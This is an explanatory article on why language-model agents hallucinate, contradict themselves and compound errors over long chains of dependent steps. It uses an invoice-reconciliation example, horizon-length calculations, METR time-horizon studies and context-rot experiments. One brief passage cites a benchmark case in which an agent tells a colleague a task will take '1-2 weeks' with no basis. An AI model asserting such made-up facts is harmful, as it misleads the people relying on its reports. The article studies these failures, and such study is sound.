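# Hallucination and inconsistency in language models as context fills up during long chains of dependent subtasks

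## What happens inside the context when a model works through a long task?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can answer a question, and if a user gives it tools, such as a search engine or a command that opens files, it can write requests to use them and so work through jobs that would take a person hours. Models fail on long jobs in ways they do not on single questions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on such work, describes models that solve research-level problems in one pass but, over a task of several hours, lose track of an earlier decision or declare a half-finished job done. Models on long tasks also contradict what they wrote before and report things that do not exist.

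A model's only information about the task, apart from what it learned in training, is in its context, the single growing document that it reads.

### Tokens and the context window

Models read and write text in units called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the usual rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, in English. The ratio differs between languages, and two models can divide the same sentence differently. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the context is all the text available to it when it writes the next token, including the answer so far.

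The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers using Claude, compares it to working memory, as distinct from the vast body of text the model was trained on. Instructions, documents, images, tool descriptions and tool results all count towards the limit. Thinking models are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning counts too, even when the user never sees it.

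In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) recalls that context windows jumped from about 128,000 tokens to a million in 2024, and that the hope at the time was that developers could put everything into the context and let the model sort it out. Claude models now have windows of 200,000 or a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, so the window no longer seems a tight constraint for many jobs.

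### The agent loop

An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request into one text. The model reads it and writes either a message to the user or a request to run a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the request and the tool's output to the text, and sends the whole text to the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user, which can be after hundreds of tool calls.

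The harness has to send everything again because each request to the model is "independent and stateless", as OpenAI's developer guide puts it. Nothing passes from one call to the next unless it is in the text. Some services store the conversation and resupply it themselves, but the earlier text still takes up room in the window. The loop Bolin describes only appends text, so a wrong number that the model writes at step 12 is still there, unchanged, at step 60. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the growth of the context as the number of steps times the average output of a step. The full record of one run, with its reasoning, actions and results in order, is called its trajectory.

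### An agent with eighty invoices

Suppose a small company gives an agent a folder of 80 supplier invoices and asks for the total it owes. The agent opens one invoice per step and writes down the new running total. It also keeps a list of the suppliers it has already seen, because it must ask each supplier once for a tax number. In the first message, the user tells the agent to leave any invoice above 5,000 euros out of the total and flag it for a manager.

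If the instructions and tool descriptions take up 4,000 tokens and each invoice, with the agent's notes on it, adds 1,500, the context holds 22,000 tokens after step 12, 94,000 after step 60 and 124,000 at the end. The model processes the whole context at every step, which adds up to about 5 million tokens over the run. A folder twice the size would bring the total to nearly 20 million. Bolin acknowledges that the amount of text the harness sends over a run grows quadratically. Developers reduce the computation by caching, which reuses earlier results for the unchanged front part of the text, but as Anthropic points out, cached text still occupies the window.

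The running total and the list of suppliers are carried state, meaning values or facts that the agent must keep correct from step to step. The agent only adds to the list, whereas it updates the total after almost every invoice, so by the end the context contains dozens of old totals and one current one. The 5,000-euro rule never changes, but the agent has to apply it 80 times.

A dependent subtask is a step that can't be done correctly without the results of earlier steps. Opening invoice 13 and reading the amount doesn't depend on any earlier step, but adding that amount to the running total does, because it needs the total from step 12, which needed the total from step 11. *Beyond Semantic Organization*, a 2026 paper on agent memory, similarly describes an agent's state as the product of a chain of decisions, each building on the ones before it.

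Now let three things go wrong.

At step 11 the total is 18,450 euros. Invoice 12 is for 1,290 euros, but the agent copies the amount as 1,920 and writes a total of 20,370 instead of 19,740. Invoice 13 is for 410 euros. The agent reads and adds this amount correctly, but the new total of 20,780 is still 630 euros too high, and so is every total after it. By step 59, someone who checked only the totals would count 48 wrong answers, although the agent had made only one mistake.

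Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, separate the two kinds of wrong answer in a task where nearly every step depends on earlier ones. Their agent uses 196 tool calls to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a short fingerprint, and must carry four numbers from each call to the next. When a run goes wrong, they put the first error into a correct program and compute the fingerprint that this error alone would produce. The same check works on the invoices. If every later total is wrong by exactly 630 euros, nothing new has gone wrong with the total since step 12.

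At step 60 the agent opens an invoice for 7,200 euros and adds it to the total, as it did with the smaller ones. The rule against this is still in the context, about 90,000 tokens earlier. Adding the invoice is an inconsistency, meaning output that contradicts the model's instructions, its earlier output or the recorded state of the task. It would also be an inconsistency if the agent asked a supplier already on the list for its tax number a second time.

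In its closing report, the agent lists a printing firm's invoices as numbers 0417, 0418, 0419 and 0420, and gives the amount of 0419 as 845 euros. The folder contains no invoice 0419. A hallucination is output stated as fact that neither the context nor the world supports. The invented invoice is a fabrication, a kind of hallucination in which the model gives a specific answer when its sources contain none. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test cases for agents, includes an office example in which a colleague asks the agent how long something will take, and the agent answers "1-2 weeks" although it has no information about this.

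The definitions make finer distinctions than everyday usage does. The misread amount at step 12 is a hallucination because the invoice in the context has a different figure. Had the agent read 1,290 and added it up wrongly, that would be an arithmetic error. The total at step 13 is false but not a hallucination, because it follows from the wrong total from step 12, which is in the context. Zhang and colleagues also treat hallucinated actions as only one part of all wrong actions, but they include actions that violate the instructions or ignore the agent's own history. On their usage the lapse at step 60 would be a hallucination too. Keeping such lapses separate from hallucinations is useful, if only because the checks are different. Checking the lapse at step 60 means comparing the output with the first message, while checking invoice 0419 means looking in the folder.

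### Steps, tokens and share of the window

"The task got too long" can mean that it had too many steps, that the context held too many tokens, or that the context filled too much of the window. In an ordinary run all three rise together, but they are different quantities. For example, if some folders contain long invoices that add 6,000 tokens each instead of 1,500, the token count and the share of the window used both go up, while the number of steps stays the same.

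| Folder | Steps | Tokens at the end | Share of a 200,000-token window | Share of a 1,000,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 short invoices | 80 | 124,000 | 62% | 12% |
| 20 long invoices | 20 | 124,000 | 62% | 12% |
| 80 long invoices | 80 | 484,000 | does not fit | 48% |

If agents fail more often on 80 short invoices than on 20 long ones, the number of tokens cannot be the reason, and the number of steps cannot explain why they would fail more often on 80 long invoices than on 80 short ones. Chen and colleagues argue that the research literature often confuses the number of steps a task requires with the number of tokens a model can attend to. For example, a model can work through a very long task in a short context if the harness keeps summarising.

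Experimenters can separate the effects of context length and number of steps in several ways, though none is perfect. One is to run the same task several times and change only the context. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) does this by comparing the naturally growing context with compressed and padded versions. Padding adds tokens without adding steps, as the comparison requires, but compression can remove information along with the tokens. Another way is to group finished runs by context length. *ProgramDistill* (2026), which sets agents programming tasks of varying depth, compares deep and shallow tasks among runs with similar context lengths. This is weaker evidence than setting the length in advance, because a deep task that happened to produce a short context may have been unusual in other ways.

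The share of the context window in use is the hardest factor to isolate. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) measures it directly, as the token count divided by the model's maximum of 131,072, but only for one model. Within one model, the share is always proportional to the token count. Separating their effects requires models with different window sizes, and those models usually differ in many other ways.

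The table does not account for the content that comes with added length. Length "never grows alone", as *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) puts it, because every token added to a context is also content. Sixty more invoices add sixty amounts that resemble the one the agent needs, while sixty pages of weather reports would not. Two contexts of equal length may therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

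### What happens at the limit itself

A model working through the folder of 80 long invoices fills a 200,000-token window at step 33. The software around the model determines what happens next.

The simplest outcome is that the request is rejected. By default, OpenAI's developer interface returns an error if the input exceeds the window, and Anthropic's returns the error "prompt is too long". If the input fits but leaves too little room for the answer, recent Claude models write until the window is full and then stop, possibly mid-sentence. In either case, the user can see that the job has stopped.

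The software may instead cut off old text. OpenAI offers a setting that drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits, and Anthropic notes that chat applications can work on a "first in, first out" basis. In the invoice task, this removes the message with the 5,000-euro rule first and then the notes on the earliest suppliers, while the latest total remains. The agent carries on without any error message, asks the early suppliers for their tax numbers again and adds every large invoice to the total. From outside, this looks just like the lapse at step 60 in the folder of short invoices, where the agent failed to apply a rule that was still in the context. Telling the two failures apart requires the exact text that the model received at that step.

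The harness can also have a model summarise the history and then continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold, and OpenAI lets other developers set their own threshold, so an agent may lose the original wording well before it reaches the context limit. Qi and colleagues object that cutting and summarising both destroy information irreversibly, and that a bigger window only delays the loss. They are right that the information is gone from the context, but the agent can sometimes recover it from elsewhere. It can reopen an invoice that is still in the folder, for example, though a rule that existed only in the conversation is lost unless someone saved a copy.

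### Four candidate causes

A reconciliation that ends in a wrong total, a broken rule and an invented invoice could have four different causes. First, errors may multiply with the number of steps, because even a small chance of a slip at each invoice adds up over 80 of them, and dependent subtasks pass every slip on. Second, the length of the input may itself lower accuracy, which researchers call context rot. An agent could then miss the rule at step 60 without having made any earlier mistake. Third, the model's own mistakes may make new ones more likely, which is known as self-conditioning. The agent would then not only pass on the 630 euros but also, with that error visible in its context, become more likely to misread the next invoice. Fourth, the agent may lose information it has to carry, because the software cut it or summarised it badly, or because the agent never wrote it down in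 a usable form. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lists context rot and the loss of task state as separate difficulties, and Pai and Xian likewise distinguish compounding errors and self-conditioning from the effect of length. In an ordinary run, all four become more likely to cause errors with every invoice the agent opens, and the final report alone doesn't show which of them did.

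## How quickly would errors add up if every step were equally reliable?

The first of the four causes is occasional slips that add up over many steps. Their effect is easy to calculate, and the result gives a baseline for judging the other three causes. If an agent fails much sooner than the calculation predicts, something else must also be causing errors.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

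Step accuracy, p, is the probability that the agent carries out a step correctly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) works out how step accuracy limits task length, assuming that p is the same at every step, that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. If so, the chance of two correct steps in a row is p × p, and the chance of n correct steps is p^n. At a step accuracy of 99%, the agent with the 80 invoices would get through the folder without an error in 45% of runs. Pai and Xian's agent, which needs 196 correct tool calls to compute its fingerprint, would succeed in 14%.

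Horizon length, H, is the number of steps a model can complete without error at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, that is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | 50% horizon, in steps | Success over 80 steps | Success over 196 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.02% | almost never |
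| 95% | 14 | 1.7% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 69 | 45% | 14% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 92% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% | 98% |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Going from 99% to 99.5% adds 69 steps, while going from 90% to 90.5% adds less than half a step.

Sinha and colleagues also use the formula to calculate the step accuracy needed for a given horizon. For the 50% horizon to grow from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last, so someone who tested only single steps would think progress was tapering off while the length of a feasible job kept doubling.

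Users who need more than even odds of an error-free run need a much lower error rate. To finish 80 steps without error 99% of the time, the invoice agent could make only about one error in 8,000 steps.

### Rising hazards and repaired errors

The hazard is the probability of a first error at a given step, given no error before it. In the baseline it is always 1 − p. Now suppose it rises slowly, so that at step i it is 0.001 + 0.00001i, reaching 0.005 at step 400. Multiplying the chances of success at each of the 400 steps gives about a 30% chance of finishing without an error, compared with 67% if the hazard had stayed at 0.001. The 50% horizon drops from 693 steps to about 285. After the first 100 steps, however, the success rate is 86% with the rising hazard and 90% with the constant one, so a short test could easily miss the difference.

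Evidence suggests that real models depart from the baseline in this direction. Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy fell during a simple running-sum task. Hou and colleagues, in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), gave models repetitive tasks with a single correct output and found that accuracy dropped sharply, typically between 10 and 300 items, far short of filling a 100,000-token window. If errors were independent, the logarithm of the success rate would fall in a straight line as the number of items grew, even if some positions were randomly harder than others. Hou and colleagues therefore propose that errors at different positions influence one another. But the line would also bend if the chance of error at each item simply rose with position, so the sharp drop is evidence against the baseline but doesn't show that errors cause more errors.

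Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that small inaccuracies build up in attention, the process by which a model weighs earlier tokens, without causing a visible mistake until they are large enough to change the token it writes. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, one for the noise and one for how many wrong tokens are plausible. It matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on various tasks, including arithmetic, with deviations in some cases. If they are right, a model that breaks down on a long sum may still be able to reason about sums.

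Recovery, by contrast, makes success more likely. If an agent makes an error at one step in a hundred but catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error. An agent with p = 0.99 then behaves like one with p = 0.999, and its chance of success over 196 steps rises from 14% to 82%.

This assumes that the agent repairs the error before a later step uses the wrong result, or redoes every step that depended on it. It also assumes that the check never introduces errors. If the check changes one right result in a hundred to a wrong one, the error rate becomes 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1.1%, slightly worse than with no check.

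### Are long outputs doomed?

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, are "exponentially diverging and doomed" because their errors compound. If each token has an independent chance e of making the answer wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual example of a 1% error rate, at which an answer of 100 tokens is correct only 37% of the time.

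At an error rate of 1% per token, a 700-token page would be free of errors less than once in a thousand attempts. Models write coherent documents many pages long, so either the error rate per token is far below 1%, or models correct many of their errors, or most errors don't matter.

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that most tokens are nearly safe. A few "key tokens", such as factual claims and logical operators, depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, while grammar and the surrounding words largely determine the rest. They cite a measurement that put the key tokens at about 9% of natural text. With k key tokens among n, their formula is

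P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the others. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens. If every token carries a 1% risk, it is correct about once in 23,000 attempts. If only 90 tokens carry that risk and the others none, it is correct 40% of the time.

That is a large improvement, but if 9% of tokens are key at every length, k grows in proportion to n and success still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Avoiding exponential decay requires k to grow more slowly than n, which Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise but do not measure. If k grows like the logarithm of n, success falls as a power of n. If k grows like the square root of n, success follows a "stretched" exponential, which falls faster than a power of n but more slowly than an ordinary exponential. If k stops growing because a long argument rests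 on a limited number of decisions, extra length no longer reduces the chance of success. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates on a single benchmark.

Their hypothesis seems plausible for an essay that commits to a thesis on its first page and then elaborates, but it fits a chain of dependent subtasks badly. Each invoice has a new amount to read and a new total to write, so 160 invoices contain about twice as many key tokens as 80. For such work, the objection mostly means that n should count steps instead of tokens, and p^n still applies.

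An experiment could test the two views against each other by changing the amount of text per decision. One agent could write a single line for each invoice and another a paragraph. If every token carries the same risk of error, the agent writing paragraphs should fail much more often. If only the amounts and totals matter, the two should do about equally well. The paragraphs would also lengthen the context, so the experimenter would need to remove them after each step.

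### A half-life for agents

The best-known measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa and colleagues introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of each agent's success rate against the human times. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses a 50% success rate.

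Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a simpler curve fitted METR's data about as well. This curve assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, as measured by the time a human would need. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two.

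Under the half-life model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, those lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, and Ord considered the difference within the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. Humans didn't follow the same curve. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard would mean about 6% at 12 hours, but their measured success rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

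*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which Ord published in February 2026, withdrew his constant-hazard model. A reanalysis had fitted a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter is 1 if the hazard is constant and below 1 if it falls. The shape was below 1 for every AI model and near 0.6 for most of them, while for humans it was about 0.37. On this reading, agents that survive the early part of a task become less likely to fail as they continue.

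Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve can't support this conclusion. Suppose that half of all invoice folders contain clean scans, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and half contain blurred ones, with an error rate of 5%. Across all folders, the hazard at the first step is about 2.6%. By step 61, nearly all the runs on blurred folders have failed, and the hazard among the surviving runs is about 0.3%. The average hazard has fallen even though it hasn't changed in any folder. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that success curves of the kind METR fits, however precisely measured, can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

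Repeating a task can show whether folders differ in difficulty and whether the hazard rises during a run. In the example, a single run of 60 steps succeeds 49% of the time. If all folders were equally hard, two runs on the same folder would both succeed in 24% of cases, but here they both succeed in 44%, because the clean folders usually succeed twice. Single runs of 120 steps also succeed 44% of the time, because the hazard within each folder is constant. If the hazard rose during a run, two 60-step runs would both succeed more often than one 120-step run would, because the second run would start again at the lower hazard.

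Zhao applies this comparison to METR's published records and finds no evidence that hazards fall within tasks. For all five of the most capable models in the older data release, the estimates point to a rising hazard, even when Zhao compares only runs from separate batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault. The pattern is less clear in the newer release, where three of the five models with enough data show it. Among tasks for which METR had actual human times rather than estimates, none of the ten leading models clearly shows it.

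Even the clearer result could mean either that errors compound within a run or that tasks taking people longer are disproportionately harder for an AI. To tell these apart, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths. Scoring every step would also help, since a final pass or fail doesn't show where the first error occurred.

### What a horizon of 27 hours means

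In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. If the hazard were constant within a task, the chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work would have dropped from 50% to about 2.5%. Compounding sets a fixed limit on task length only if the error rate stays the same, and so far it has kept falling. Kwa and colleagues attributed much of the earlier growth to greater reliability (a higher p) and a better ability to adapt to mistakes (recovery).

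The dispute about the shape of the curve matters most to users who need high reliability. If the 50% horizon is 27 hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes, while a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6 implies less than a minute and a half. In a January note by one of the original authors, METR (2026) explains that measuring 99% horizons would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

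The 50% horizons are also uncertain, though their growth is better established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that plausible systematic errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

None of these figures is a number of steps. METR stresses in its note that the horizon is the amount of human labour an AI can replace at a 50% success rate, not how long the AI can work on its own. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish time horizon from the number of sequential decisions a task requires. If a person takes a minute per invoice, the folder of 80 takes them as long as an 80-minute debugging job that depends on finding one misplaced character, but the folder requires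 80 correct additions and the debugging job may require a single insight.

A constant hazard per human-minute would therefore mean a constant step accuracy only if every minute contained the same number of equally difficult steps. METR's data provide evidence against this. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) fits a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI across 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

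## Does a longer input by itself make a model less accurate, and why?

The calculations above take step accuracy as given, but a longer input, the second of the four causes, may lower it. If so, the invoice agent is more likely to misread invoice 60, when its context holds 94,000 tokens, than invoice 1, when it holds 5,500. The clearest tests keep the task the same and change only the amount of surrounding text.

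### Finding a fact and using it

Early tests of long inputs mostly measured whether models could find information in them. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Kamradt published in 2023, the experimenter hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. Models soon came close to perfect scores, and researchers made the search harder. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models use a passage less well when it is near the middle of the input than when it is near the start or end. RULER (Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) added tasks that require tracking variables or combining scattered evidence. NoLiMa (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) removed the words that the question and the hidden sentence had in common. For example, to answer which character has been to Helsinki from a sentence saying that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, the model must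 know that the museum is in Helsinki.

A wrong answer on any of these tests can mean that the model didn't find the passage or that it found it but failed to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the two. They split each problem into the evidence, which contains everything needed for the answer, and the question, then inserted Paul Graham essays between them until the input reached the length they wanted. They used four tasks that models do fairly well on when the input is short: adding up three of 50 listed variables, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programming problems (HumanEval). In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word and counted any deviation as a failure.

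Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta with a 128,000-token window, recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly both with no filler and at 30,000 tokens. But its accuracy in answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

Recitation worsened much less than accuracy did on the variable sums and the programming problems, but the two fell by similar amounts on school mathematics. With 7,500 tokens of essays, Llama's accuracy on the variable sums dropped from 96% to 37%, while the share of problems it recited perfectly dropped from 100% to 92%. At 30,000 tokens, it got 11% of the sums right and recited 83% of the problems perfectly. Much of the drop in accuracy had already occurred at 7,500 tokens, about 6% of the model's window, so a nearly full window can't be the cause.

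The recitation test shows that Llama could find the evidence when told to copy it, and "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title refers only to this. The test doesn't show that Llama found the evidence while answering. On MMLU, the prompt asked only for the number of the correct option, so the model had no opportunity to write the evidence out first.

In one case, though, the model clearly found the evidence and still failed. The input gave x1 as 100, x2 as equal to x1, and x3 as x2 plus 46. When asked for x3, the model answered 146. After Du and colleagues added 25,000 blank spaces to the input, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, but three lines later it wrote that it couldn't determine x3 because it didn't have the value of x2.

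### Spaces, masks and moved evidence

The essays might distract a model as well as lengthen its input, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, which carry almost no information. In another version, they masked the filler, which blocked the model's attention to it. The model could then attend only to the same text as in the short problem, but the evidence and the question were 30,000 positions apart. In a further version, they put the spaces before the evidence, so that the question came right after the evidence. Llama lost accuracy in every version. The losses below are in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler. Starting accuracy varied by up to about two points between versions.

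| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays between | Spaces between | Masked filler between | Spaces before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | about 96% | −85 | −48 | −50 | −20 |
| School mathematics | about 87% | −12 | −7 | −20 | −7 |
| Exam questions | about 63% | −24 | −20 | −21 | −19 |
| Programming | about 57% | −48 | −32 | −50 | −18 |

On the exam questions, Llama lost roughly 20 points regardless of the filler's content or position. On the variable sums, the loss shrank from 85 points to 48 when spaces replaced the essays, and to 20 when the evidence was moved next to the question. The filler's content and the distance between the evidence and the question evidently matter much more for some tasks than for others.

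Mistral-7B, the other open model, showed the same pattern. It lost 8 to 34 points with masked filler, and 8 to 17 with the evidence next to the question. At 30,000 tokens it was close to the limit of its 32,000-token window, but it had already lost 44 points on the variable sums with 7,500 tokens of essays.

Larger commercial models generally lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o still got every variable sum right and lost 1 point on the exam questions, 3 on programming and 7 on school mathematics. Gemini 2.0 also kept its perfect score on the sums, and its school mathematics score was 8.6 points higher with 15,000 spaces and 6.2 higher with 30,000. On programming it lost 11 points with 7,500 spaces but fewer than 2 with 30,000, which is hard to reconcile with a steady effect of length. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so changes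 of a few points may be noise.

The results for Claude are unreliable. Its rows for variable sums and programming are identical, which suggests a copying error in the table. The paper also calls the model Claude 3.5 in one place and Claude 3.7 in another. On the exam questions, Claude's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Weaker reasoning alone would push accuracy towards the 25% expected from guessing, so many of these answers were probably refusals or in the wrong format.

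The evidence that length itself reduces accuracy is strong for the two small models, even at lengths far below the context window's limit, but inconsistent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. However, blank spaces are the mildest kind of filler, and an agent's context contains tool results and old notes.

### What Chroma found in 18 models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) used more varied filler and tested more models, 18 in all, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Its title is now the common name for the decline. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause trouble, because it sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages from a large collection so that a model can work with a short input. However, it also published the code needed to repeat its tests.

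Chroma first ran the needle test with hidden sentences, or needles, that resembled the question to varying degrees. NoLiMa had already shown that models struggle when the question and needle share little wording, but Chroma calculated that 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions also require outside knowledge, such as where the Kiasma museum is. In Chroma's version, the answer was always in the text. Models found even the needles that only loosely resembled the question when the input was short. As the input grew, they began missing those needles sooner than the ones that closely matched the question. Only the surrounding text had changed, so the difficulty of the needles alone can't explain the misses.

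Next, Chroma added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, which the needle identified as writing every week. The distractors contained the best advice from a college professor, the worst advice from the classmate, advice from a high-school classmate, and advice the narrator no longer believed in. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The effect grew with the length of the input.

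Of the model families, GPT models gave confident wrong answers most often and Claude models least often. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in particular tended to reply that the text contained no answer. Both kinds of reply count as errors in an accuracy score, but an agent's user can more easily notice a missing answer than a wrong one.

Even when the filler was unrelated to the question, the order of its sentences affected accuracy. All 18 models did better on average when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when it kept them in their original order, although the length and topic were the same. Chroma also describes an earlier experiment in which models had to work out the result of a fixed number of operations on a list. Adding operations that cancelled each other out hurt accuracy more than adding commands that only printed something. This result matters more for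 agents than the results from padding with spaces, because most of what fills an agent's context looks like work on the task.

In a test closer to ordinary use, Chroma asked models 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. It tested each model with the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, and with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did markedly better with the short version. Thinking before answering raised the scores for both versions but didn't close the gap. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly answered that the conversation didn't give the dates. The comparison measures how much a user would gain by supplying only what the question needs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the long version also contained misleading passages and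 required a search that the short one did not.

Chroma also gave the models a task that required no search or reasoning. The input was one word repeated between 25 and 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in the text ("apple apple apples apple"), and the model had to copy it exactly. All the models it scored got worse as the text grew. Many repeated the common word until they reached their output limit, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced strings that weren't in the input. Qwen3-8B, given 5,000 repetitions of "golden", wrote that it needed to take a break and might go to the beach. The models placed the different word correctly most often when it came near the beginning.

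The score in this task measures how much of the copy matches the original, so occasional wrong words at a constant rate would leave it roughly flat as the text gets longer. A constant risk per word of going completely off track would lower the score on longer texts, because a 10,000-word copy has many more chances for that to happen than a 25-word copy. The model's own output also makes up half of the context by the end. The task therefore doesn't separate the effect of input length from that of the number of steps, or possibly from that of the model's earlier mistakes.

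Agents also become less accurate when given material they don't need. In *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 64 long tasks and added descriptions of tools that were useless for the task. The agents solved fewer of the same tasks as the number of useless tools rose.

### Scores near a million tokens in 2026

Most of the models above date from 2025 or earlier. For newer ones, the most widely reported long-input test is MRCR, in which the model has to pick out one particular item from several similar requests in a long conversation. The eight-needle version has eight similar requests, so the model can't succeed by searching for matching words, because they all match.

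*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared the scores of the leading models in March. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* relayed more figures from Anthropic, and CodingFleet, which sells coding software, added two later models.

| Model | Input length | Eight-needle score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76–78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 million | 65.1% |
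| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 512,000 to 1 million | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 million | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 million | 18.5% |

All of these models could accept a million tokens, but the best scored about four times as high as the worst. The advertised window is therefore a poor guide to how well a model uses it. Sonnet's score rose from 18.5% to 65.1% in one release, and OpenAI's doubled between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

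Even the best of these models scored lower on longer inputs. On the same test at 256,000 tokens, Aigazine reports about 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. At a million tokens, Opus scored about 15 points lower and Gemini about 21 points lower. On the simpler test with a single needle, CodingFleet reports 96% for GPT-5.5 and 99% for Gemini 3 at a million tokens. At that length, Gemini could find a unique sentence almost every time but picked the right one of eight similar items only a quarter of the time.

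Progress has not been steady. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as its predecessor, and All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, an article on Anthropic's report about the model, confirms that Opus 4.7 got worse at finding several needles but better at programming and following instructions. CodingFleet attributes the drop to a deliberate trade-off in favour of honesty. If so, the model may have lost some points by declining to answer, as Claude models often did in Chroma's tests.

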